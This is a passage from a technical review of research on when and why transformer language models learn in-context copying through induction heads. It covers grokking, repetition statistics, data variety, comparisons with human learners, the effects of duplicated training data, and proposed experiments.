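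The dates look much harder to reconcile. For a batch size of 512 and a context size of 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts an onset at about 780 updates, not 38,000. But the formula predicts when a head's attention score first rises, while Lv and colleagues tested whether a model could find one of 50 sequences and copy its whole ending. They gave no credit for partly correct endings, so attention to the right tokens could appear long before their test detected any copying.

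### Whether models "grok" copying

Researchers first saw *grokking* in small networks trained on small datasets. A network fits its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones, and much later its accuracy on new examples rises sharply. Lv and colleagues argue that language models learn to copy in a similar way. They note that copying improves sharply long after the training loss levels off, and that the timing doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, much as the speed of grokking doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. They also found that induction heads formed in shallow layers before deeper ones, which resembles an account of how circuits develop after grokking.

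The analogy led them to try *regularisation*, a family of methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely and that are known to encourage grokking. They tested two:

- **Attention dropout**, which randomly ignores 10% of the attention weights during training, moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion. Accuracy fluctuated more along the way but finished higher.
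- **Weight decay**, which steadily shrinks the weights, improved the final accuracy. Lv and colleagues don't report that it brought the surge forward.

These results may be useful even if the analogy with grokking is wrong. Regularisation can improve a network for many reasons, so an improvement is only weak evidence that the network was grokking.

The main difference is what the models had learned before the surge. In grokking, the training and test examples come from the same task, and the network has already solved the training examples, usually by memorising them. The language models were learning to predict ordinary text, and a flat loss doesn't mean they had learned everything they could from it. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss doesn't measure copying, because the model can keep lowering it by getting better at other things.

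They argue that copying on ordinary text levelled off early, because Olsson and colleagues' measure of the benefit from context stopped growing after about 4,000 updates, or 1.85 billion tokens. They treat this plateau as the equivalent of fitting the training set. But other studies find that copying begins at roughly this point, so the later surge may be the model getting better at a difficult copying test long after it first learned to copy.

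The batch experiment doesn't correspond closely to the grokking result either. In grokking studies, a larger dataset gives the network more distinct examples to learn from, whereas a larger batch makes each update less noisy. The critical batch size would explain why reducing the noise stops helping, without involving grokking. The published measurements of the order of the layers come from a single model.

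### Chance and model size

Even a good formula can't predict exactly when copying will appear if the onset varies between runs with the same settings. Baherwani and colleagues measured this variation in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten versions of each size that differed only in their random seed. They gave each model one prompt containing a repeated string of digits and looked for the first checkpoint at which the right digit was the most probable next token. That checkpoint varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million succeeded, and larger models tended to succeed earlier.

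Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, found that seeds made little difference and that model size had no significant effect. However, their 95% confidence interval for the effect of size allows for a model with ten times as many weights to start anywhere from about 26% earlier to 33% later.

The two studies also use different criteria for when copying appears. An attention score can rise as soon as one head starts to find earlier tokens, and averaging over many random sequences makes the measured onset more stable. To pass on a single prompt, the model has to rank the right token first, so a small difference between two runs can make one pass at a much later checkpoint than the other. Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because different prompts gave slightly different onsets, but they found the same general pattern when they used several. Larger models may therefore turn the same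 early attention pattern into correct answers sooner. To test this, researchers could measure both the attention scores and the accuracy of all ten seeds at every checkpoint.

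## How to tell whether the amount of text matters

A formula for when copying begins is useful only if the model eventually learns to copy. The 12-layer model that Armeni and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles barely learned to copy, whereas GPT-2 copied almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that the size of the training corpus was important, but the two models differ in several other ways. Later studies also found induction heads in small models after only a few tens of millions of tokens.

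### The Wikipedia model and GPT-2

The table gives each model's median repeat surprisal for lists of ten unrelated nouns, where 100% means no retrieval.

| Second list | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 88% | 2% |
| Reordered | 92% | 58% |
| New nouns | 99% | 96% |

Seeing the same nouns again in a different order improved the Wikipedia model's result by 7 percentage points compared with seeing new nouns, and seeing them in the original order improved it by another 4. The corresponding improvements for GPT-2 were 38 and 56 points. Changing small details of the story, such as Mary's name, also weakened the Wikipedia model's retrieval but not GPT-2's.

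Yet the two models were about equally good at predicting Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model had a *perplexity* (2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits) of about 40, and GPT-2 had one of 37.5. The comparison is rough because the models split text into different tokens. Still, a model can evidently predict encyclopedia articles fairly well while copying badly.

Armeni and colleagues also trained versions with 1, 3 and 6 layers on the same articles. The one-layer version was as insensitive to the order of the nouns as the three-layer one, and sensitivity to order emerged gradually with 6 and 12 layers. The researchers could not tell whether depth or size was responsible, because the number of weights rose with the number of layers, from 30 million to 108 million. The number of attention heads also rose, from 3 to 144. None of this explains the gap between the 12-layer model and GPT-2,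 which has the same number of layers and heads.

The LSTM in the study had 182 million weights, more than any of the transformers, and a perplexity of about 42 on Wikipedia, but it still retrieved little more than the gist of a list. When the researchers shortened the text between the lists from 26 tokens to 4, the LSTM's surprisal fell by 5% for lists of three unrelated nouns and 4% for lists of five. For related nouns, it fell by between 12% for three nouns and 5% for ten. The order of the second list again made little difference, so the extra weights did not make up for the LSTM's architecture.

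### What else differed

| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Wikipedia articles | About 8 million web documents |
| Amount listed | 40 million tokens | 40 gigabytes |
| Vocabulary | 28,439 tokens | 50,257 tokens |
| Weights | 108 million | 124 million |

GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text is roughly 10 billion tokens at about four bytes per token, or 250 times the 40 million listed for the Wikipedia model. The 40 million may be a mistake, because the paper lists 102 million tokens for the LSTM, which learned from the same corpus. The transformer's tokeniser splits some words into pieces, so it should produce more tokens than the LSTM's. Even if the correct figure is 102 million, GPT-2 had about 100 times as much text.

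GPT-2 was almost certainly trained for many more updates too, although Armeni and colleagues don't give the number for either model. The Wikipedia model's batches contained 12 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, so one pass through 40 million tokens took about 3,300 updates. For this setup, Aoyama and colleagues' formulas, which use batch size and context length, predict that attention scores start to rise after about 3,100 updates and copying accuracy after about 10,900.

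Training ended when the loss went five consecutive evaluations without improving by at least 0.01 bits. If that happened within the first three passes, training may have ended while the model's copying circuit was still developing, because copying can keep improving after the loss levels off, as it did for Lv and colleagues.

The optimiser is another possible cause. Adam sets its step sizes from a running average of squared gradients. With the common decay rate of 0.999, that average covers roughly the last thousand updates. The paper lists 0.1 for the 12-layer model, which would make the average depend almost entirely on the latest batch. This may also be a misprint, but if it is correct, the model's training was unusually noisy.

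### A small corpus can be enough for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues trained their models for only one pass through the text. With batch and context sizes close to the Wikipedia model's, a two-layer model began to form induction heads after about 53 million tokens.

*What Survives the Reset* provides a closer comparison, because its model has 12 layers and 127 million weights. Trained from random weights on web text, the model formed induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words (about 21 to 42 million tokens, or 1,300 to 2,600 updates). So a model about as deep and large as the Wikipedia model can form induction heads from no more text than that model had.

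These results come from measuring attention in repeated random text, so they don't directly contradict the result from the noun lists. To score 2% on the noun lists, a model must also give each noun a high probability after the part of the story about a coffee break. The Wikipedia model's small advantage for nouns in their original order could come from weak induction heads.

Researchers could measure the Wikipedia model's attention heads and give the noun-list test to the small web-text models. If the Wikipedia model has strong induction heads, its problem is turning attention into predictions. If it has none, something other than a shortage of text probably prevented them from forming, since a similar model formed them with as little text.

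The kind of text is one candidate. The researchers behind *What Survives the Reset* also trained the same architecture on 100 million words of three other kinds of text:

- ordinary English
- English with every word replaced by its part of speech, such as "noun" or "verb"
- Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually close

The models formed induction heads on the first two but not on the brackets. The amount of text was the same each time, so 100 million words is not enough if copying does little to help the model predict the text. But brackets differ from web text much more than Wikipedia does, so this doesn't show that Wikipedia's content caused the poor result.

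### Learning to copy from folk tunes

With music, researchers can keep the corpus fixed and vary how much repetition the model has access to. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on 729 folk tunes from the Nottingham collection. Each token was the pitch of the melody, or a rest, at one sixteenth-note step. Folk tunes often repeat whole sections, and the files contained these repeats in full, so copying was an excellent way to predict the next note.

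Fathi trained ten models, differing only in their random seed, at each of three context sizes. Every model made 200 passes through the same tunes, or about 17,400 updates. A prediction had a *repeat in view* if the 16 tokens before it had also occurred earlier in the model's context.

| Context size | Predictions with a repeat in view | Runs that learned to copy well | Final loss, in bits per token |
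|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.8% | 0 of 10 | 1.49 to 1.61 |
| 96 | 16.5% | 6 of 10 | 0.89 to 1.40 |
| 192 | 53.0% | 10 of 10 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

The amount of text and the number of updates were the same in every row, so neither can explain the difference. The most likely reason is that a longer context contains more repeats. Models with a 48-token context ended up worse than models with a 6-token context.

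At 96 tokens, chance had a large effect. In the six successful runs, the loss plateaued for a long time, then fell abruptly anywhere from the 41st pass to the 172nd. In the main experiment, Fathi had stopped each run after 20 passes without improvement, which would have ended two of these six runs before they learned to copy. With 192 tokens, the loss fell between the 34th and 60th passes in all ten runs.

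Another test confirmed that the models were copying. In models with a context of 336 tokens, Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrences of a repeated passage. The models' loss on the repeat rose from 0.19 to 1.06 bits, while overwriting the same amount of unrelated music had no effect. Fathi didn't examine the attention heads, so the link to induction heads is only an analogy.

#### More variety from the same tunes

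During training, Fathi usually *transposed* the tunes, shifting all the notes of a passage up or down by the same random interval. This gives the model more varied sequences without changing how often each tune repeats itself, because repeated sections still match exactly in the new key.

With a context of 336 tokens and no transposition, one of three runs copied much better than the other two. The average loss was 0.81 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With transposition, all three copied well, and the average loss fell to 0.41 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.006. At 192 tokens, transposition halved the average loss, from 1.15 to 0.57 bits.

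Variety might have helped by making the tunes harder to memorise, which would make copying more useful. But it also made the runs longer. Without transposition, every model reached its best score on new tunes within 24 passes and then began to overfit, so the stopping rule ended training by about the 44th pass. With transposition, models with these longer contexts learned to copy between the 31st and 49th passes. So the models without transposition may have needed either more variety or just more time.

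Transposition helped at some context sizes but not others. At 96 tokens, the three runs without it had similar losses, averaging 1.09 bits, compared with an average of 1.27 bits with it. Only one of the three runs with transposition learned to copy well.

Fathi also used a second collection, O'Neill's *Music of Ireland*, which provided 738,000 training tokens instead of 382,000. The three runs at 96 tokens now had similar results, even though only about 10% of predictions had a repeat in view. This could mean more text makes copying easier to learn, but each pass also contained about 2.6 times as many updates, and three runs are too few to establish much. If each run had a 60% chance of success, all three would succeed 22% of the time.

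### When position gives the answer away

A model can fail to learn copying from a large corpus if a simpler rule works just as well on all of it. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a trigger token appears twice. The model has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first.

In their training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the first answer and the second trigger. If that number, or gap, is 3, the sequence is:

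x x x **T A** x x x **T** → **A**

The second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. An induction head finds the answer by matching the second trigger to the earlier T. But a model could also learn to attend to position 5 whenever the sequence ends at position 9, regardless of which tokens it contains. This *positional shortcut* is always right in training, but it fails if the gaps are 1 and 5, because the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer is at position 3.

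Kawata and colleagues proved that the variety of gaps in the training data determines which method a simplified transformer learns. They measure variety with the *max-sum ratio*. If a fraction q(ℓ) of the training sequences have a gap of ℓ, then:

max-sum ratio = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps)

A lower ratio means more variety. If several gaps are equally common, the formula gives:

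| Gaps in the training data | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.41 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15 | 0.20 |

The last three rows all have six different gaps, but the ratio is lower when the gaps are longer. Attention starts out spread evenly, so each token in a short sequence gets a larger share, which gives short sequences a stronger effect on learning. When the gaps are short, the shortest one therefore dominates learning.

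According to the theorem, the model learns to copy correctly at any spacing if the ratio is below a threshold. If the ratio is above a slightly higher threshold, the model fails on some spacings not in the training data. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens.

Each training sequence strengthens two associations. One links the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer. The other links the trigger token to whatever followed it earlier. Varying the gap divides the positional learning among many pairs of positions, while every sequence still strengthens the token association. Using more kinds of trigger has the opposite effect because it divides the token learning instead.

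Longer gaps help the model learn to copy, but training on them takes more compute. Kawata and colleagues worked out the mix of gaps that needs the least compute for a target ratio of 1 divided by the number of triggers, assuming that compute grows with the square of the gap. In that mix, each gap's frequency is proportional to its length. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the sequences.

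A model needs enough data even when the data is varied. In the theorem's version for finite training sets, the number of sequences that guarantees the result grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size, other things being equal. This number is sufficient, but a real model may need far fewer sequences.

#### Evidence beyond the theorem

The proof covers a one-layer model that receives the identity of the previous token at every position, so it doesn't have to learn a previous-token head. The model gets only one large update to its output weights and one to its attention weights. In experiments with this model, Kawata and colleagues used 8,192 training sequences throughout and changed only the range of gaps and the number of triggers. Accuracy on new gaps rose as the range widened, so variety mattered even with the same number of sequences and updates.

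They then trained a full three-layer transformer that had to find the previous token for itself. A wider range of gaps again improved accuracy on new spacings and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, but the change was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also reports a threshold in the variety of the training data. Below it, the model turned to memorisation, while above it the model abruptly formed an induction head and its best loss on new data was much lower. Each run lasted 10,000 updates, so the difference didn't come from longer training.

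These experiments show that the number of tokens is an incomplete measure of a corpus. A billion tokens with one fixed gap would still have a max-sum ratio of 1. But this shortcut probably doesn't explain the Wikipedia model's poor copying, because names and phrases in encyclopedia articles recur at irregular distances. Kawata and colleagues also studied models that identify each position by its absolute number. Many newer models encode the distance between tokens instead, which may make different shortcuts possible.

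### An experiment to separate the causes

No study has independently varied the amount of unique text, the number of updates and the rate of in-context repetition. An experimenter could do this with a 12-layer model, keeping the tokeniser, optimiser, batch size and context size fixed.

The experimenter varies the number of unique tokens by drawing samples of 10 million and 30 million tokens from 100 million tokens of web text. The corpora then differ in size but come from the same source.

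Every model trains for 61,000 updates with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about a billion tokens in total. Saved checkpoints show what each model could do after fewer updates. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, so that an early checkpoint isn't partway through a schedule designed for a longer run. Every run should finish, even if its loss levels off.

To vary in-context repetition, the experimenter divides the documents into 64-token passages and swaps none, half or all of them between documents. Swapping scatters a name that recurs throughout one article across many contexts, so in-context repetition falls while the corpus keeps the same passages. It also breaks up topics, so another control could swap passages only between documents on the same subject.

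It is impossible to change the number of unique tokens at a fixed number of updates without also changing how often the model rereads the text:

| Unique tokens | Passes after 6,100 updates | Passes after 61,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| 30 million | 3.3 | 33 |
| 100 million | 1 | 10 |

If the model trained on the smallest corpus copies worst, the cause may be too little variety in the text or too many passes over it. Comparing the loss on training text with the loss on new text would show how much the model had memorised.

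At each checkpoint, the experimenter should measure prefix-matching scores, accuracy on repeated random tokens and surprisal on new noun lists in all three versions. This would show whether a model lacked induction heads or had them but still predicted the nouns poorly. The results would point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely cause of poor copying |
|---|---|
| Copying appears after a similar number of updates for every corpus size | Too few updates |
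| Models with more unique tokens copy better after the same number of updates, and extra passes don't close the gap | Too little unique text, or too much rereading |
| Copying gets weaker or later as more passages are swapped, whatever the corpus size | Too little in-context repetition |
| Every model copies well | Something this experiment did not vary, such as the source of the text or the optimiser |

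The causes may also interact. For example, a larger corpus might help only when repetition is rare, because a small corpus would then contain too few useful examples. Testing all nine combinations of corpus size and swapping would reveal such an interaction, which changing one factor at a time could miss.

Three seeds per combination would require 27 runs. A run of 141 million tokens took about 40 minutes on one GPU in *What Survives the Reset*, so the whole experiment would need roughly 130 GPU-hours. If the results for a combination differ between seeds, as they did for music at a context of 96 tokens, it needs about ten runs to usefully estimate how often copying appears.

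If every model copies well, the next step is to train one model on Wikitext-103 and an identical one on an equal amount of web text, again with the same tokeniser and settings. Poor copying only on Wikitext-103 would suggest that the content of the articles is the cause. If both models copy well, the most likely cause of the original result is the optimiser settings or the decision to stop training when the loss levelled off.

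## Which repetitions in the text teach copying, and which do harm

The kinds of repetition in a corpus differ in how they affect copying. In-context repetition rewards copying. If a news article mentions Anna Karlsson five times, a model can predict "Karlsson" after each later "Anna" by looking back at the first mention. In cross-sample repetition, a pair such as "New York" recurs across many unrelated articles, so the model can store it in its weights and predict "York" without looking back. In document duplication, a text such as a website's cookie notice appears in full in thousands of documents, which encourages the model to memorise all of it.

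### Frequency and reliability

In-context repetition helps a model learn to copy only if the earlier text is a good guide to what comes next. Aoyama and colleagues therefore measure it with two numbers:

frequency = repeated tokens ÷ all tokens

reliability = repeated pairs ÷ repeated tokens

A token that occurs three times in a context counts as two repeats, because the first occurrence repeats nothing. The same rule applies to pairs of neighbouring tokens. Take the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran off", with one token per word:

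| Repeated word | What followed it before | What follows it now | Repeated pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (4th word) | cat | dog | No |
| the (7th word) | cat, dog | cat | Yes |
| cat (8th word) | saw | ran | No |

Three of the ten words are repeats, so the frequency is 30%. One of the three is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is 33%. Multiplying the two gives the share of repeated pairs, 10%, or one pair in ten words.

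Frequency measures how often an induction head would have something to look up, and reliability measures how often the result would be right.

### A grid of artificial corpora

Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text so that they could vary frequency and reliability separately. They counted which tokens follow which in a collection of English web pages, then drew each new token according to those counts. Every sequence had 64 tokens, with no repeats in the first half and a chosen frequency and reliability in the second. They trained a two-layer transformer on each corpus and recorded its best prefix-matching score.

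*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reported on 50 such models, covering ten frequencies from 1% to 90% and five reliabilities from 10% to 90%. The later version of the study adds a reliability of 20%, bringing the total to 60 models.

No model formed induction heads at a reliability of 10%, even when 90% of tokens were repeats. At a frequency of 10%, heads formed when the reliability was 30% or more but not when it was 10% or 20%. Aoyama and colleagues summarised the grid with a fitted formula, in which the best prefix-matching score reaches 0.5 when:

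reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed for a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 3% | 59% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 16% |

The formula does not fit every result exactly. For example, the model with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30% formed induction heads even though it falls slightly below the fitted line. According to the formula, if the reliability is halved, the frequency must be about six times as high to compensate.

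#### Why reliability matters more

A frequency of 10% with a reliability of 30% produced induction heads, but a frequency of 30% with a reliability of 10% did not. Both settings should give the same number of repeated pairs, 3% of tokens. The difference is in how often copying would be wrong:

| Per 1,000 tokens | 10% frequency, 30% reliability | 30% frequency, 10% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | 100 | 300 |
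| Copying would be right | 30 | 30 |
| Copying would be wrong | 70 | 270 |

Aoyama and colleagues did not test why this matters, but a calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a model that doesn't look back gives a probability of 1% to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Learning to raise this to 30% in the first corpus saves about 1.12 bits per repeated token, while raising it to 10% in the second saves only 0.21 bits. The second corpus has three times as many repeated tokens, but copying still saves almost twice as much per token of text in the first (0.11 bits, compared with 0.06).

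The comparison is also uneven because the two corpora contain different amounts of repetition. In the published sampling procedure, a copied token is itself a repeated token, so it creates another opportunity to copy. As a result, repeated pairs make up about 4% of the second half of each sequence in the successful corpus and 3% in the other.

This effect is largest when reliability is high. At 90% reliability, each chance repeat starts a copied run that averages about ten tokens, so when the nominal frequency is 1%, the actual frequency is several times higher. The grid therefore probably understates how much frequency matters.

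### Repetition in ordinary text

Aoyama and colleagues also measured both numbers in four real corpora. These are the averages with GPT-2's tokeniser:

| Corpus | Frequency, 64 tokens | Reliability, 64 tokens | Frequency, 2,048 tokens | Reliability, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC100 (web pages) | 17% | 7% | 53% | 17% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 21% | 16% | 59% | 31% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 22% | 14% | 61% | 32% |
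| The Pile (mixed sources) | 34% | 35% | 72% | 56% |

Both numbers rise with the length of the context, which helps explain why models with very short contexts fail to form induction heads. They also rise when the tokeniser has a smaller vocabulary, because it splits more words into pieces and each split word that recurs adds a repeated pair. With Llama 3's larger vocabulary, the figures for the Pile at 2,048 tokens fall to 68% and 48%, though the Pile still ranks first.

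The boundary from the artificial corpora doesn't apply directly to real text. Models trained on 64-token passages from CC100 formed induction heads at an average reliability of only 7%, whereas no artificial corpus with a reliability of 10% produced any.

One likely reason is that words vary widely around the average. In an article about Anna Karlsson, "Anna" may be followed by "Karlsson" nearly every time, while "the" is rarely followed by the same noun twice. A head can learn from the reliable cases. In the artificial text, every token had the same repetition rates, so none was especially reliable.

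Even real text can contain too little repetition for induction heads to form. They did not form when Aoyama and colleagues selected CC100 passages so that only 30% contained any repeated pair.

The two measures also count some repeats that teach little about copying. If "of the" occurs twice in a passage, the repeat raises the reliability, but a model that knows English can predict "the" after "of" fairly well without copying.

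### Dependence, categories and common words

The artificial corpora inherited many features of English from the web pages. To find out which of them matter, Aoyama and colleagues designed new corpora that varied three properties:

- **Dependence between neighbours:** whether the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- **Categories:** whether the vocabulary contains groups of tokens with similar successors, much as nouns and verbs do.
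- **Overall token frequencies:** whether all tokens are equally common, follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve or follow a *Zipfian* distribution. In a Zipfian distribution, a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in natural languages.

Categories require dependence, so there were nine possible combinations. The researchers tested each at three levels of repetition, using prefix-matching scores to detect induction heads:

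| Text | 10% frequency, 10% reliability | 10% frequency, 30% reliability | 90% frequency, 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian, with dependence and categories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zipfian, with dependence only | No | No | Yes |
| Uniform or Gaussian, with dependence | No | No | Yes |
| Any distribution, without dependence | No | No | No |

Categories and a Zipfian distribution made a difference only in combination, and only near the boundary. They were not enough when there was very little repetition and unnecessary when there was a great deal.

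The bottom row is weaker evidence than it appears. At the highest level of repetition, models trained on text without dependence had low prefix-matching scores but did well when Aoyama and colleagues tested their output on repeated random tokens, so they may have copied by some other mechanism. The text also wasn't entirely free of dependence, because forcing pairs to repeat makes neighbouring tokens within a sequence depend on each other. Finally, the underlying process was much less predictable without dependence (9.5 to 13.3 bits per token, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 with it), which could also have affected the result.

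### Burstiness and rare classes

The idea that the distribution of training data matters goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). They trained models to label handwritten characters, a task in which a model can either find a character's label in the context or memorise it. Singh and colleagues later trained models on the same task for longer.

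In a *bursty* input, the final character appeared three times among the eight labelled examples. Another character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't find the answer by choosing the most common label. In other inputs, the characters were random. Tests with randomly assigned labels again measured use of the context, and tests with familiar characters whose labels were missing from the context measured memory.

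Several changes to the training data made models better at using the context and usually worse at memorising:

- **More bursty inputs**, because the context contained the answer more often.
- **More kinds of character.** Performance improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the images. Each character became rarer, so its label was harder to memorise.
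- **Several possible labels per character**, with one label used consistently within each input. Memory alone could then no longer determine the answer.
- **More variation between drawings** of the same character, which hampered memorisation more than it hampered use of the context.

Burstiness and a large number of characters were both necessary for learning to use the context. LSTMs and other recurrent networks of similar size did not learn to do this from the same data.

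Burstiness raises both frequency and reliability, as Aoyama and colleagues define them. If an input contains image 1, label 1, image 2, label 2, image 1, label 1, image 3 and label 3, in that order, two of its eight items are repeats, so the frequency is 25%. The second image 1 is followed by the same item as the first, but the second label 1 isn't, so the reliability is 50%.

Chan and colleagues also made some characters much more common than others. As the imbalance grew, the models got better at memorising the common characters and worse at using the context, because each common character had one fixed label to memorise. In the artificial text of Aoyama and colleagues, where a Zipfian distribution helped induction heads form, even a common token had many possible successors, so memorising the usual ones still left the model uncertain.

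In a Zipfian distribution, an item's probability is proportional to 1 divided by its rank raised to an exponent. An exponent of 0 makes every item equally common, and a higher exponent makes the imbalance stronger. Chan and colleagues found that, on average, models did well at both using the context and memorising when the exponent was about 1, which is close to its value in many languages. They called this a sweet spot, but later work explained the result differently.

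### People and transformers on the same task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave people and small transformers versions of the same task. Their experiments included 530 people in total.

Each participant saw an image in the centre of a screen, surrounded by a ring of seven images and seven digits. One image in the ring matched the central one, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that match. Nobody told the participants the rule, but they received feedback after each of 150 training trials. They could discover the rule, which works for any image, or memorise the digit for each image.

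Four groups of about 30 people each trained with a different Zipfian exponent. With an exponent of 0, every trial had a new central image. With an exponent of 4, the same image was in the centre in 139 of the 150 trials.

The researchers then tested the two strategies separately. New images required the rule, while familiar images with no match in the ring required memory. Guessing among the ten possible digits would be right 10% of the time.

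| Training | Learners | New images (rule) | Familiar images (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0 | People | 86% | 7% |
| Exponent 0 | Transformers | about 100% | about 10% |
| Exponent 4 | People | 17% | 97% |
| Exponent 4 | Transformers | about 10% | about 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched from the rule to memory when the exponent was around 1. A second experiment with 120 new participants replicated the human results.

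The matching image was in the ring in every training trial, whatever the exponent, so in-context repetition stayed constant and only repetition across trials changed. Even when the context always contains the answer, a learner may not use it if memorising is easier.

The individual results also explain the apparent sweet spot at an exponent of 1. Some transformers learned the rule and others memorised, so on average the models seemed to do both. None did both well, and the few that scored above chance on both tests had memorised some images and otherwise guessed among the digits in the ring.

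About 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people learned both strategies from a different mixture, in which half the trials used an exponent of 0 and half used an exponent of 2, in random order. Language has a similar mixture of familiar phrases and new names.

The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied images first did better on new images than people who saw repeated images first, and the two groups did equally well on familiar images. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

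The transformers solved the task with a circuit like the one for copying. One attention head linked each image to its digit, and a head in the next layer found the matching image's digit. To see how people solved it, the researchers blurred the screen except for a small area around the mouse pointer. People trained on varied images usually moved the pointer to the matching image and then to the correct digit. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show that human brains contain anything like attention heads.

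### How duplicated documents damage copying

Document duplication is an extreme form of cross-sample repetition, because an entire text recurs word for word. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens of mostly unique text, with a small portion repeated many times.

Repeating even a small fraction of the training data could seriously harm a model. In one case, 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up 10% of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one with 400 million, even though the other 90% of its training text was unique.

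Duplicated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. In one comparison, it raised the loss on new text by about as much as making the model 1.15 times smaller, but raised the loss on a copying test by as much as making it three times smaller. The test used a paragraph repeated several times, which normally becomes easier to predict with each copy. With the most damaging number of repeats in training, the model's loss did not fall with further copies of the paragraph.

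Prefix-matching scores fell too, which suggests that duplication had weakened the induction heads. Hernandez and colleagues propose that memorising the repeated documents used up much of the model's capacity and shifted it away from general methods such as copying. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove that competition for capacity caused the drop in copying and prefix-matching scores.

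### The most damaging number of repeats

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues revisited this question in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (June 2026), using a newer architecture and matching the amount of training text to each model's size. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million weights. They kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each one appeared.

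The largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, including 690 million from repeated documents. These could be 69 million different tokens seen 10 times each, 4.5 million seen about 155 times, or 230,000 seen 3,000 times. The loss on new text was highest at around 155 repeats.

At the worst repeat count, the loss was typically about 3% higher than without repetition. Lowering the loss by 3% takes a lot of computation. The largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition with 67% of the compute. The 67% figure is approximate because it depends on a curve fitted to just six models.

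The number of repeats that did the most harm was smaller for larger models. It was about 1,400 for the smallest model and fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of weights. If the trend continued, the number would be about six for a model with 10 billion weights. For 100 billion weights it would be below one, which is impossible, so the trend cannot hold at every model size.

An intermediate number of repeats may do the most harm because the model sees the repeated documents often enough to memorise much of their text, and there are enough of them for this to take up significant capacity. With few repeats, no document has much influence, and with thousands, the pool of repeated documents is so small that memorising it takes little of the model's capacity.

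Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in linear regression, so the peak doesn't depend on attention. Their regression model included only some of the variables that determined the answer, and the missing ones acted like random errors. Across 100 different examples, these errors partly cancel, so their sum is typically only 10 times the size of a single error. If the 100 examples are copies of one example, the errors are identical and their sum is 100 times the size of a single error. The regression therefore fits a coincidence in the copied example as if it were a real pattern.

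The study measured only the loss on new text. It didn't test copying or examine induction heads, so it confirms that an intermediate number of repeats is harmful but not that copying suffers most.

Removing exact duplicates may not remove all harmful repetition. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes that different documents would cause. In more capable models, a document and its translation pushed the weights in similar directions, whereas weaker models responded more to surface features such as the language. Translations may therefore act more like duplicates as models become more capable. The paper did not measure how this affects copying.

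### Why one kind of repetition helps and another hurts

The effect of a repetition depends on whether the earlier occurrence is in the context when the model predicts the later one. Suppose Karlsson's name appears five times in one article, and the next article is about someone else. Learning to copy a name from earlier in the context will still help with the next article, whereas memorising Karlsson's name won't. If the article about Karlsson instead appears 100 times in the corpus, in separate contexts, the model can't copy from one appearance to another, so it can predict the article's opening only by memorising it.

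Duplicating the article can also stop the repetition inside it from teaching copying, because a model that has memorised the article can predict the later mentions of "Karlsson" without using the earlier ones.

Moderate repetition across samples can help a model learn sooner where to attend, as Zucchet and colleagues found in their associative recall task. But too much repetition makes memorising the easier strategy, as it did for the people and transformers who saw one image in almost every trial.

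To test this explanation, researchers could keep the share of duplicated text at 10% and compare documents with many internal repeats to documents with few. If memorisation removes the training signal for copying, prefix-matching scores and accuracy on repeated random tokens should fall as the model memorises the duplicates, but not when it trains on unique documents with the same internal repetition.

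## How to trace copying to training documents and change its timing

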